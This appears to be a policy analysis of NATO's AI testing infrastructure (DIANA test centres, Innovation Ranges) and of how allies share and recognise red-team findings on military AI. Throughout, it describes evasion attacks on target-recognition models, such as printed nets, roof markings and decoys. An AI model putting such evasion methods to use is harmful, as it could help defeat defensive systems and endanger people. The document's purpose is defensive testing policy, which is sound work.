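In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO listed among its intended outcomes the "key elements" of an alliance-wide landscape for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. NATO says these elements will use the test centres affiliated with DIANA, its accelerator for start-ups.

In its first AI strategy, from October 2021, NATO wrote more tentatively that national AI test centres "could support" its ambitions, perhaps partly because DIANA did not exist yet. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted the change of verb and found the newer text much more detailed on testing.

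However, the older text went further on attacks, calling for security certification requirements for AI, including tailored audits for "stress-testing", which comes close to red-teaming. NATO left this out of its published summary of the 2024 strategy, where the passage on adversaries deals mainly with disinformation. The summary does call for test facilities to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows NATO's principles of responsible use. One of those principles is reliability, which includes security, so a centre could attack a system to check its security, but the summary doesn't require this.

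By late 2026 NATO had a large network of affiliated centres and five pilot ranges in various states of readiness. In 2024 it also planned a baseline of best practices for testing and certifying AI, but it doesn't mention one in the overview of its innovation work updated on 30 November 2026. The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 promotes AI and "fail-fast, learn-faster" experiments. It includes plans to measure the gains from adopting AI, but none of its sample measures covers how well AI withstands an attack.

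### How DIANA's network works

DIANA's test centres are existing laboratories and test sites. A centre applies through its country's defence ministry, according to NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025). DIANA's Board of Directors, which has one member from each NATO country, then decides whether to accept the centre, as it did for a batch of 28 that NATO (2023) announced. In Luxembourg, the defence directorate and the national innovation agency chose the candidates together, according to Luxinnovation's *Luxembourg joins NATO's DIANA network*.

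Joining doesn't change who owns a centre. For example, four of Canada's 13 sites are in Ottawa, and the Ottawa Business Journal lists them as a testing ground for connected technology and three National Research Council laboratories.

A start-up gets its technology tested in five steps:

1. DIANA announces a challenge based on a defence problem. Companies compete to solve it with dual-use technology, which has a civilian market as well as military uses.
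2. DIANA picks the winners. For its first group, in 2023, it chose 44 companies from more than 1,300 applicants.
3. Each winner receives a grant without giving up any shares. Çıtak (2025), in *NATO’s DIANA program brings startups into the future of defense*, put it at €100,000 for a six-month programme.
4. Some companies advance to a second phase worth €300,000 each, according to Cision's *Estonia Emerges as a Key Player in NATO DIANA Defence Innovation Effort*.
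5. A company that wants a test can apply for extra money to cover the centre's fee, as DIANA's *Test Centres* explains.

DIANA can therefore end up paying for the test, but neither its page nor NATO's says who owns the results. The contract between the company and the centre presumably settles this, and a company that ordered a test would normally expect to control the report. Suppose a university finds that a roof pattern hides lorries from the detector on a start-up's drone. The public descriptions don't say whether the university could warn an army about to buy that drone.

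NATO's DIANA network grew from 90 test centres to 182 in March 2024, across 28 countries, according to the UK government. NATO has not given a newer exact figure, and in June 2025 it wrote of "over 180". NATO's *DIANA Network*, a list of the centres, covers only 26 countries, so the other two may have only accelerator sites, which coach start-ups. Canada has 13 centres on the list, Britain has six and the United States has three. Australia and New Zealand are outside NATO and have none.

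### Which centres could attack an AI system?

NATO's list gives each centre's name, country, year of joining and website, but not its services. The names are enough to rule out many centres, such as a welding laboratory in Slovenia, a cancer biology centre in Belgium and a solar energy centre in Türkiye.

Other centres could test the equipment around the AI. The Estonian foundation CR14 helps run a cyber range that private companies can use, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Open Cyber Range*. A drone maker could have people try to break into a copy of its ground station there. The *6G Test Centre* at Finland's 6G Flagship offers a 5G and 6G test network and can measure radio equipment at frequencies up to 330 GHz. France has put a flight-test centre on the list. A company could learn a lot about its radio link or airframe at these sites and still not know whether a printed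 patch fools its detector.

Three centres seem to come closest to offering adversarial testing of AI:

- MITRE, in the United States, keeps the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI and led NATO's exploratory team on threats to coalition AI. It clearly has the expertise, but the list doesn't show whether DIANA's start-ups can hire it for an attack.
- The AI centre at Politehnica Bucharest has a simulator for self-driving cars based on real data, its own test data, and tools for explaining a model's decisions, according to Politehnica Bucharest's *Test Center*. It doesn't list adversarial testing.
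- The GATE Institute in Bulgaria evaluates, verifies and validates companies' ideas in big data and AI, according to The Recursive's *Bulgaria’s GATE Institute becomes NATO test center for big data and AI*. That is broad enough to include attacks, but it doesn't promise any.

The Bucharest tools would suit a red team. If an explanation tool showed that a driving model relied mainly on one road sign to recognise a junction, a tester could alter that sign in the simulator and repeat the drive hundreds of times. The centre would need someone to design the attack, but probably not much new equipment.

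Most of the laboratories that have published attacks on military-style AI are missing from the list. It omits TNO, which used a faint pattern to stop a detector from finding vehicles, and Belgium's Royal Military Academy, which is developing camouflage against AI. Norway's FFI appears only through a site called ICE Worx Arctic. The list covers centres that joined in 2023 and 2024, so it may be out of date. Still, NATO's research on attacking AI and its testing service for start-ups seem to have developed largely separately, and adding TNO might improve adversarial testing more than adding another dozen general laboratories.

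### The Innovation Ranges

NATO's newer test sites are its Innovation Ranges, where companies can test products in more realistic conditions. They are part of the Rapid Adoption Action Plan of June 2025, which aims to get new technology into allied forces within 24 months. The plan allows one year for testing once someone has identified a possible solution, according to the Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges*.

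On 24 June 2025, six countries signed a letter of intent to set up the ranges, according to the Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Finland prepared to host NATO Innovation Range* (2025). A letter of intent normally records the signers' plans without binding them. The table gives the ranges' subjects from NATO (2026) and their progress from Shephard Media's *All of NATO’s innovation ranges may be operational this year*.

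| Host | Subject | State in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | Uncrewed systems and defences against them | In use |
| Estonia | Cyber and information technology | In use |
| Finland and Sweden | Future communications | In use |
| Netherlands | Shallow waters and the seabed | Expected within four months |
| Italy | Underwater systems | Under construction |

The UK Defence Journal reported that Tarja Jaakkola, a NATO assistant secretary general, gave reporters a higher count in May, saying that all five were in place.

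None of the five is dedicated to AI, but companies bring AI to several of them. The Atlantic Council says the first event, in Finland in December 2025, included secure data exchange in "contested electromagnetic environments" and AI that helps commanders make decisions. Its account doesn't mention anyone trying to deceive that AI.

### Failures in the Latvian forest

The Latvian range, at the Sēlija Military Training Area, has been the most active. It depends on a decision by Latvia's government to exempt it from the usual restrictions on airspace and electronic warfare tests. Organisers can therefore arrange a test within days, while some European countries need months, according to the UK Defence Journal. The exemption may be the range's greatest asset for adversarial testing, because few places let a team jam satellite navigation outdoors.

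Latvia's Autonomous Systems Competence Centre runs the range and buys drones for the country. It held the first campaign from 9 to 13 March 2026 and planned four more for the year. Companies tested interceptor drones and electronic warfare equipment with technical experts from the centre and NATO countries, who also judged how ready the products were for use, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *NATO’s Innovation Range for uncrewed systems held in Sēlija* (2026).

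More than 90 percent of the electronic warfare products failed in the first round, Major Modris Kairišs, the head of the centre, told reporters. Many companies had designed them to stop commercial drones, but the range used heavily modified battlefield drones with radios that hopped between unusual frequencies. The test was hard because the targets behaved like an enemy's. An AI detector tested only on clear pictures of unpainted lorries could fail in the same way.

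Some of the companies then refused to take part in the second round because they feared for their reputations. Kairišs thought they had misunderstood the range, which he described as a place to improve products, "not to sell the products". He is right about what a test is for, but the companies' caution is understandable when the organiser is also a customer.

Later results are also harder to interpret when companies that failed don't return. Suppose 40 jammers enter the first round and three work. If 25 of the companies that failed stay away and nobody improves their jammer, three of the remaining 15 will still work. The success rate will rise from 7.5 percent to 20 percent, which makes it look as if the range helped.

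Companies publicise good results. Christopher Müller, who runs the German drone maker RDC Systems, valued a NATO radar measurement of his aircraft's speed for marketing, since "nobody believes you when you say we are this fast". *In Latvia's pine forests, NATO's drone future takes shape* (Tidey, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone operators compared competing systems side by side, and companies then received detailed assessments from NATO. The published accounts don't specify which governments receive those assessments, or whether allies that have bought a company's product learn of its failures. The organisers and visiting experts presumably saw much of the testing themselves.

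At Sēlija in May, Ruitenberg watched an interceptor that uses AI, called Blaze, from the Latvian company Origin Robotics. Radar detects the target, computer vision follows it, and an operator decides whether to set off the warhead. Blaze hit its target drone in light rain. An interceptor from the Swedish company Nordic Air Defence missed on the second of its three attempts, and one from the Latvian company Eraser failed on its first.

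This was a demonstration, and Ruitenberg doesn't describe the target drone doing anything to confuse the software. A red team could fairly cheaply paint the target to blend into the pine forest around the range, or release a second drone as a decoy just before the interceptor closed in. If Blaze followed the decoy, its engineers could study the recording, change the software and fly again.

### Access for companies, but less for governments

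NATO's 2024 strategy says that "Allies and NATO" need access to specialised laboratories and test facilities. But NATO describes DIANA's centres as available for technology from the companies that win DIANA's challenges. A British ministry that wanted to test a French army drone would have no obvious way to do so through DIANA. It could hire one of the laboratories directly, but France would still have to hand over the drone.

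Secrecy is another obstacle. Many of the sites belong to universities, civilian institutes or companies, and a laboratory without cleared staff and secure computers couldn't accept a classified detector. But all nine French entries on the list belong to the DGA, the French defence procurement agency, and the American ones include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research. These sites may well be able to handle secret systems, but DIANA membership doesn't by itself give an ally access to that work.

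Start-ups also have little reason to spend their test money on adversarial testing. DIANA's page about the centres lists benefits such as validating a product under different conditions, improving interoperability and demonstrating civilian uses. A company with funds for one more test will probably choose whatever its next customer wants to see. If defence ministries started asking for red-team results before buying, DIANA's funding could pay for the tests without any change to the network.

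NATO had good reasons to build DIANA around companies. Its leaders created it partly to draw on civilian innovation, and in the 2021 strategy NATO acknowledged that the private sector and universities lead in AI. Using existing laboratories also let NATO double the network at once, which it could hardly have done by building 92 new ones. Small companies also need the help. Müller tried to attend a test at a new German site in May and found it "not that easy", while he had already been to Latvia three times that year. If DIANA classified every test, many civilian start-ups would probably stay away.

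The ranges are a more promising route for governments than DIANA's centres, and some governments have begun to take it. In May 2026 the Netherlands and Latvia signed a letter of intent that lets Dutch forces use Sēlija regularly for exercises and tests with drones. *Latvia Offers a Testing Ground* (Teige, 2026) reported that delegates from the Electronic Warfare Coalition, a group of Ukraine's supporters, inspected the site in November. Jaakkola has also named the ranges as a possible subject for cooperation with Japan, South Korea and Australia, which would make Australia the fourth Five Eyes country with access to them.

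Allies are gaining more shared facilities. DIANA and Ukraine signed a memorandum on 29 October 2026 that should let them develop and test technology together, according to NATO (2026). The next day Latvia opened AlliedTechLabs, a centre for testing AI and 5G and 6G communications, with the involvement of the Pentagon's office for advanced wireless technology, according to Militarnyi's *Latvia Opens Military AI and 6G Communications Testing Center With U.S. Participation* (2026). The centre will use military 5G networks and test under conditions close to real operations. The announcement doesn't mention adversarial testing of AI.

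Sēlija already supports testing close to level 3 of the scale, except that companies rather than armies bring the systems. The Dutch could reach level 3 by bringing a drone from their own forces and letting a Latvian team try to defeat it. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on who could keep the recordings.

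## Who may see an ally's red-team report?

When an army's own red team writes a report at home, allies can read it only with the owner's consent, which is level 4 of the scale. If two countries instead test a drone together at a shared range, both have a claim to the recordings.

A hypothetical example shows how a report's owner decides who may see it. An American army red team tests the target-recognition model on a reconnaissance drone. The model finds 92 percent of uncovered lorries but only 31 percent of those under a printed net. The report contains these figures, the file for printing the net, details of the model supplied by the contractor that built it, and a proposed fix.

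Three people outside the United States would like to read the red-team report on an American drone's detector. A British engineer looks after a drone that uses the same model. A Polish officer's army flies a different drone, but its detector was built from the same public model as the American one. A New Zealand scientist has no drone to protect but studies defences against the kind of attack the report describes.

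### Classifying and marking the report

The testers use the programme's security classification guide to look up how secret each finding is. An official with the power to classify information signs the guide in advance. In January 2025, the Pentagon replaced its manual on such guides with *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025).

The guides apply the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). A notice from ISOO (2026), the office that oversees American classification, shows that the order was still in force in August 2026. Officials may classify information about vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The order forbids them to classify something merely to avoid embarrassment, but that rule is hard to enforce here because a figure of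 31 percent would both embarrass the programme and help an enemy.

Under the guide, the fact that the army red-teams the model might be unclassified, while the success rate and the net's pattern are SECRET. Testers mark each paragraph separately so that someone can later remove the secret ones, which works only if some paragraphs leave out the success rate.

A further marking can name the countries that may read the report. "REL TO USA, GBR, NZL" makes it releasable to the British and New Zealand governments but not to the Polish one. NOFORN bars all foreigners, though the Pentagon reserves it mainly for intelligence. Allies can't see a SECRET report with neither marking until somebody approves its release. Even unclassified pages may be restricted. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.24* (2023) provides markings that limit who may receive technical information, for reasons such as intellectual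 property and export control.

### The disclosure decision

If the marking doesn't settle the matter, the report goes to a foreign disclosure officer. The governing text is the National Disclosure Policy, NDP-1, which sets the criteria and limits for giving classified military information to other governments, according to DSCA's *National Policy and Procedures for the Disclosure of Classified Military Information*. (DSCA is the Pentagon agency that manages arms sales to other governments.)

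Outsiders can't read the current rules in full. The Pentagon reissued its directive on applying NDP-1 in November 2023, and the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list from the renamed Defense Department, shows that opening it requires a departmental certificate. An older public version, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), set five tests:

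- The disclosure fits American foreign policy towards the country.
- It fits American military aims, and a leak would not create an unreasonable risk.
- The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
- The United States gains at least as much as the information is worth.
- The disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

The British engineer has the best case for seeing the report, because Britain needs the details to repair the same model and can send back its own results. The Polish officer could argue that American troops in Poland rely on information from Polish drones, but might not need the contractor's details. The New Zealand scientist would have the most trouble meeting the last test, because he or she needs the method more than the American success rate.

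The officer who handles the request may not have the authority to grant it. DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of its current manual, requires consent from a disclosure authority in the part of the department that produced the information. The official who classified the information must also consent in writing, unless it is already marked as releasable to that country. The two governments normally need a security agreement as well.

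NDP-1 also limits the classification level of the information each country may receive. An interagency committee decides on most exceptions, and only the secretary or the deputy secretary can grant one alone. The limits vary by type of information, and the 1992 text put equipment in service and equipment under development in separate categories, so whether a country may read the report could change when the army adopts the drone.

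The Polish officer may never learn that the report exists. American officials must avoid giving a false impression that they are ready to share, and the 1992 directive required them to remove, where practical, references to non-releasable documents from papers they hand over. This prevents awkward requests, but the army with the related flaw then can't explain why it needs the report.

The 1992 rules were looser in wartime. During actual or imminent hostilities, a senior American commander could give information classified up to TOP SECRET to an allied force taking part, if combined operations required it. Such a disclosure might stop a Polish battery from relying on a detector that misses lorries under nets, but it would leave little time to retrain the detector.

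### The contractor's secrets

The report also contains the contractor's trade secrets, such as how it trained the model. Under the 1992 directive, officials couldn't disclose proprietary information without the owner's consent unless legislation allowed it. The contractor might refuse to let a British competitor see its design, or not want a foreign customer to know that the model failed. The army could offer a version without the design. That would probably be enough for the Polish officer, but it might leave out what the British engineer needs for the repair.

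Export control applies when the contractor talks to foreigners directly. The army can normally send its report through government channels under a separate exemption. But if the contractor's engineers explain the repair to the British by telephone, they are exporting technical data. The Pentagon reviews such transfers, but only the State and Commerce Departments can authorise them, according to a textbook from DSCU (2024), the Pentagon's university for security cooperation.

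### What the AUKUS exemption changed

Since 1 September 2024, many of these conversations between Australia, Britain and the United States haven't needed a licence. The US State Department (2025) made the exemption final in December 2025, by which time more than 700 Australian and British organisations had become "authorised users". National government departments in the three countries qualify without joining the list of authorised users. In Britain, companies that join can use a general licence for AUKUS trade, which has its own list of excluded technology, according to the UK government's *AUKUS* guidance.

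The British engineer could therefore discuss the repair with the American contractor much sooner, but the army would first have to approve disclosure of any classified parts. The exemption allows classified transfers, but the other rules on them still apply, according to slides for exporters from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

It also excludes some technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excluded Technology List*, as it stood in December 2025, doesn't mention AI or target recognition by name. Several of its entries could still affect a red team:

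- classified equipment for countermeasures and counter-countermeasures, which could include a jammer used in the test
- anti-tamper parts not yet installed in the equipment they protect, and the related technical data
- most items under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to limit the spread of missiles and large drones
- anything in the Munitions List's category for items that fit nowhere else, unless the department specifically allows it

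Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024) reports that the department narrowed the list by removing an exclusion specific to source code and allowing certain drone flight-control systems. The department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and found that the list would still exclude about 18 percent. It handled those in 16.6 days on average, so being on the list probably delays a red team less than a slow disclosure decision does.

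The rules also cover American expertise. A commenter on the rule raised a hypothetical case in which Australia hires an American firm to advise on classified surveillance electronics, and the firm uses only Australian information. The State Department replied that the exemption doesn't cover such advice if the service itself counts as classified. An American red team hired by Australia to attack such a system could therefore need American permission to tell the Australians what it found.

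The department declined requests to add Canada to the exemption, because Congress had written the law for Australia and Britain. Canada has an older exemption of its own. The department also rejected a general licence to pass unclassified items on to other NATO and Five Eyes countries in support of AUKUS. The exemption therefore doesn't help the New Zealand scientist or the Polish officer.

The United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* calls for further changes to the exclusion list and warns of the political risk that a country might be suspended from licence-free trade. A joint red team that relied on the exemption could then lose contact with its contractor halfway through a repair.

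### Sharing with one partner, four or thirty-one

If the British engineer's ministry receives the report and wants to warn Poland, it first needs written permission from the American agency that produced it. Under the conditions in the 1992 directive, a recipient can't show the information to a third country, or even admit having it, without that permission. This is originator control, the rule that information may be passed on only with the consent of the country that produced it.

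US government agencies can control their information in a similar way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign disclosure of classified information* lets one agency give another's information to a foreign government under certain conditions, but the originator can mark it as needing permission first. The army might do this to stop an intelligence agency from including the net in a briefing for allies.

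Under their 1997 agreement on the security of information, NATO members may not give NATO's classified information to a non-member without the originator's consent. Readers inside the alliance must have a clearance and a need to know, so not every official in the 32 member countries can see a report given to NATO. But the United States has less control over who reads a report once it gives it to NATO.

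No single group includes all three readers, as the table shows. Its row on test agreements comes from Stanley-Lockman, who lists the agreements the United States had in 2021 for using allies' test facilities.

| | British engineer | Polish officer | New Zealand scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of NATO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member of TTCP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covered by the AUKUS exemption | Yes | No | No |
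| US test agreement in 2021 | Bilateral and five-country | None listed | Five-country |
| Link to the flaw | Same model | Related model | Research only |

The New Zealand scientist has two established channels for getting the report but needs it least. The Polish officer needs it much more but would have to rely on NATO or a bilateral decision. At a transatlantic workshop that Bekkers, Bumpers and Tucker describe, participants suggested that countries could use small groups such as AUKUS to adopt military AI at different speeds. Sharing red-team findings only within such groups could leave out an ally that flies the vulnerable equipment.

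Each additional government also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that every recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the report in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then $1-0.99^4$, or about 4 percent, with four recipients, and $1-0.99^{31}$, or about 27 percent, with NATO's other 31 members. Countries differ in how well they keep secrets, but this increase in risk helps to explain why an owner might trust every member and still not send them all the report.

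Including more countries can also limit what officials may discuss. The 1992 directive restricted disclosure at classified meetings with several countries to the level that everyone present could receive. If one of NATO's other 31 delegations may hear only CONFIDENTIAL information, the Americans can't present a SECRET success rate at the meeting, even if the other 30 may hear it.

### Who decides whether to keep a flaw?

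The United States and Britain have separate procedures for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that their agencies find. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its current public charter in November 2017. An agency submits a new flaw that isn't publicly known, and a board from several departments weighs the risk to users against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations. The charter favours telling the maker in most cases. The board can also choose a middle option, such as telling allied governments at a classified level or issuing protective advice without revealing the flaw.

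Britain's GCHQ published its Equities Process in 2018. It too favours disclosure by default, and senior officials settle the difficult cases. But it exempts flaws that a partner has already assessed and shared with GCHQ. If the United States decided to keep a flaw secret and told Britain about it, Britain wouldn't normally review that decision.

Neither public text mentions AI models. An ordinary bug in the program that loads a model file would easily fit both processes. The printed net is harder to classify because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The American charter excludes systems designed without security features, and the British one similarly excludes products that are insecure by design. An official could use these exceptions to keep a weakness in a model out of the process, although the general wording is broad enough to include it.

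Both processes are also poorly suited to an army's own weapon. They mainly decide whether to tell the maker of a widely used product about a flaw, but the drone's contractor probably already knows about the net. The difficult choice is whether to warn the developer of the public model on which the American and Polish detectors were built. A repair might protect Polish drones, but it might also improve any Russian detector based on the same model. If the army kept quiet, it could use the net against Russian drones, but Polish drones would remain vulnerable to it.

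In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector, where appropriate, through existing cyber channels. It isn't publicly clear whether either government has ever used its process to consider a weakness in a model.

### Is secrecy safer?

Secrecy makes most sense when the owner can't repair a weakness quickly. The army might need nine months to retrain the model, test the new version and install it on every drone, but an enemy with the file could print the net within a week. The repair may also be only partial, since most known defences against evasion are limited. Throughout that time, each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which an ally couldn't undo.

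If the United States keeps the flaw secret, its allies are left to discover it in combat. If British drones miss the lorries, American gunners who use the British picture will miss them too, so the secrecy can also harm the United States. An attack on one model often works on a related model, so the Polish officer has reason to worry despite flying a different drone. Allies who know about the net can also help repair the model, for example by photographing covered vehicles in weather that the American test range doesn't have.

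Keeping a flaw secret matters less if the enemy is likely to find it anyway. Suppose the enemy has a 40 percent chance of discovering the net on its own within a year, perhaps by recovering a crashed drone and studying its detector. Adding the leak risks above raises the chance that the enemy knows to about 42 percent with four recipients and about 56 percent with 31. Sharing with four seems worthwhile if they include the countries that fly the same model. Sharing with 31 is harder to justify unless many of them are exposed to the flaw.

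On these figures, the British engineer should get the full report before the American repair is complete. If the army waited until its own drones were safe, a leak would do it less harm, but the British would lose nine months. The Polish officer's case depends on whether the net works on the Polish detector, and the Americans may need Polish help to find out.

### Sharing part of the report

The army could share its method without the result, which is level 2 of the scale. Polish testers could then run the program that designed the net against their own detector. This would also suit the New Zealand scientist. But the Polish testers would have to start from scratch, and they might miss the pattern that the Americans found and be falsely reassured.

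Another option is to share a warning that leaves out the attack technique, such as "Don't rely on this detector alone to find vehicles seen from above." This would protect soldiers immediately if they had another sensor to use, but an enemy who obtained the warning would know which angle to study. If the warning is too vague, soldiers may distrust the detector where it works well, or ignore the warning because they can't tell when it applies.

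Allies recently saw a warning of this kind about encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The US government briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

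That warning is useful because people can act on it without knowing how the attack works. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, so organisations can switch to those. A drone unit that got a similar warning about its AI would have no tested replacement model to install. It could have people check the video, but that might lose the speed the army bought the AI for.

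The two cases also differ in who can check the warning. Most commonly used encryption algorithms are public, so British experts can examine the same algorithm once they know which one is affected. They couldn't confirm a claim about a secret American detector without access to the model, or at least a way to send it pictures. It isn't publicly clear which other allies Washington briefed about the encryption weaknesses, or how much technical detail the British received.

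Anonymised incident reports could help with components that many countries use. The community around ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had more than 80 member companies and organisations when DefenseScoop described its plans for protected sharing. The Polish officer would learn what to test from a report that "a detector built from this public model misses vehicles under patterned nets", without learning which army found the flaw.

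A test on a substitute model seems the most promising option for the Polish officer and the New Zealand scientist. The American team could print a different net, attack the original public model and write up that test separately. Both could then see the complete experiment, including its settings and failures, and repeat it. The army would still have to check that the second net didn't reveal too much about the first. If the attack worked poorly on the public model, that wouldn't prove the Polish detector was safe, because later training may have changed the detector.

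Before the trial, the red team could plan to run each attack on both models and record the results in separate files. This would require extra flights and printing, but the disclosure officer could then send Warsaw a report that never contained the American success rate.

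## Will one ally accept another's test results?

An ally that obtains another country's red-team report still has to decide whether to rely on it. Suppose the Dutch army spends six months attacking a camera drone in tests and finds no serious weakness. Norway could buy the same drone at once, or spend another six months repeating the tests. Under a mutual recognition agreement, countries accept each other's results without repeating the work. Allies have such agreements for factory inspections, aircraft safety and security software, but none is publicly known to cover adversarial tests of AI.

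### What recognition requires

Norway and the Netherlands would need a common standard. If Dutch testers count a lorry as found when the detector marks it once during a flight, but Norwegian gunners need a steady mark for five seconds, a Dutch pass is of little use to Norway.

Norway would also have to trust the testers. A skilled Dutch team might have had too little time, or its ministry might already have ordered 200 of the drones and not want bad news. Norway would need less trust if its engineers could see every attack, setting and failure and judge the work themselves. But secrecy rules tend to hold back this evidence, and a country that receives less of it has to rely more on trust.

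The two armies must also agree on the conditions of use. If the Dutch ran their tests over farmland in summer and Norway will fly over snow, Norway needs to know which results still apply.

### Where allies already accept each other's work

STANAG 4107, a NATO standardisation agreement, covers government quality assurance, in which a state inspector checks that a supplier meets the quality requirements in a defence contract. If Poland buys a detector from a Dutch company, it can ask the Dutch authorities to check the supplier, usually without charge. Both countries use the same NATO quality publications, which build on the civilian standard ISO 9001.

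The inspector checks only what the contract requires, so they won't look for a red team unless the contract includes one. Poland still decides whether to accept the product. The agreement could be modestly useful for AI if a contract listed the attacks that the supplier must run and the Dutch inspector confirmed that the supplier ran them.

Military airworthiness authorities decide whether an aircraft design is safe to fly. European authorities assess one another using a long common questionnaire, and one can then recognise another for particular tasks, such as approving a design. Each country remains responsible for its own aircraft and must examine anything it does differently. Australia's authority, for example, looks for differences in configuration, role and operating environment. The method suits AI fairly well, because a retrained detector would count as a new configuration and Norwegian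 snow would count as a new environment. But the method concerns flight safety, so a drone that labels tanks as lorries may still be airworthy.

The closest precedent for accepting an ally's red-teaming results is the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and the other members of the arrangement accept it. All the Five Eyes countries and many other NATO members belong to the arrangement. Members maintain trust by sending experts to observe one another's certification bodies. Buyers can read a public summary, but the detailed evaluation report stays confidential.

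The laboratories also attack the product, and the standard grades an attack higher if it takes more time, skill, inside knowledge, access or special equipment. At the second of seven assurance levels, a product has to resist only attackers with "basic" potential, while the top levels require resistance to "high" potential. Since 2014, the worldwide arrangement has recognised general evaluations only up to the second level. It also covers products tested against a jointly written profile, but recognition mostly doesn't extend to tests against attackers as capable as a hostile state. A certificate applies to one version in one configuration, and a member can decline to recognise it on national-security grounds.

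A smaller group of European countries accepted each other's test results for smart cards at much higher levels. Their laboratories had attacked similar chips for years and kept a shared, partly confidential list of attack methods. Allies could try the same with one narrow class of AI, such as detectors that find vehicles from the air. This would probably take years, because the laboratories' experience with similar products mattered as much to the smart card arrangement as the text of the agreement.

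American law also lets the Pentagon make agreements with allies to use each other's test facilities, with the visitor generally paying at least the direct costs of a test. Under such an agreement, a British team can run its own test on an American range rather than rely on American results. But the agreements don't oblige either country to accept the other's results.

| Agreement | What a country accepts | Where it stops |
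|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4107 | An ally's inspection of a supplier | At the requirements in the contract |
| Airworthiness recognition | An ally's findings on a design's safety | At differences in configuration, role and environment |
| Common Criteria | Another member's security certificate | Mostly at weak attackers, and at one version |
| US test-facility agreements | Visiting test teams | No duty to accept results |

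### What 300 trials without a failure prove

Even for ordinary reliability, a good test result has narrow limits. Suppose the Dutch fly 300 trials with the drone, and it finds the target every time. They choose the routes, times of day and vehicles at random from the conditions in which they expect to use it. If the drone fails with probability $p$ on each flight, independently of the others, its chance of passing all 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5 percent when

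$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

A drone with a failure rate above about 1 percent would have less than a one in 20 chance of this result, so the Dutch can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This limit holds only for the conditions from which the Dutch drew their trials, so Norway could exceed it even if the Dutch made no mistake in their test. Suppose a tenth of Norway's flights cross snow, where the detector misses its target 20 percent of the time. Even if it never failed elsewhere, Norway's overall failure rate would be 2 percent, twice the Dutch limit.

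The limit also no longer applies if the supplier retrains the detector. At 20 minutes a flight and ten hours of flying a day, 300 trials take ten days. If the supplier updates the detector every week, each version will be replaced before its test is finished. Engineers can run recorded video through the new version overnight, which would catch some new faults, but the recordings can't show what would happen if the drone reacted differently and flew another route.

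European defence purchases have typically taken 10 to 20 years, while an AI model may need to change within hours or days. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, calls this mismatch the "lifecycle paradox". The paper proposes incremental certification as a goal for 2027 to 2029. Testers would presumably recheck only what a change affects. That is harder for a learned model than for ordinary software, because retraining on pictures of snow can also change how the model handles farmland.

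The 300 trials did not include an opponent who searches for failures. Suppose a roof marking fools the detector every time, but only one scene in a million contains anything like it. The chance of meeting it in 300 random trials is about 0.03 percent. An enemy who discovers the marking can paint it on every vehicle, and the detector will fail on all of them.

If a red team tries 300 attacks and none works, the 1 percent limit doesn't apply, because those attacks aren't a random sample of what an enemy might try. The team can only report how hard it tried, for example that three people with black-box access, 20 working days and a printer found no roof marking that worked.

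Allies may therefore find it easier to accept a failed test result from each other than a pass. Norway, for example, could replay a successful Dutch attack in an afternoon. Allies could agree that when one country confirms a failure, every other country using the same version of the system will retest it. Suppliers would probably object that one careless test could then halt sales across the alliance, so the agreement should let them see the attack and dispute it.

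### What current AI guidance demands

NATO has tried to set common ground since its 2021 AI strategy, which contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability is the most relevant to red teams. It calls for AI to have well-defined uses, and for testing of its safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout its life, including through established NATO or national certification procedures. In effect, the principle leaves the test method and the pass mark to those procedures.

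The alliance also set up a Data and AI Review Board, with members from government, universities, companies and civil society. In February 2023 the board started work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO hoped to finish by the end of the year. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions show that their projects complied with international law and NATO's values. Those requirements are broader than security, and a project could meet most of them without anyone attacking its model. In its overview of November 2026, NATO describes the board as the focal point for governing responsible AI but doesn't mention the standard.

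Progress may have been slow partly because NATO was unsure who could do the testing and certification, and it is hard for allies to recognise a certificate before they know which bodies are competent to issue it. In its 2024 strategy, NATO acknowledged that it needed to better understand the available testing services, skilled testers, and accreditation and certification functions.

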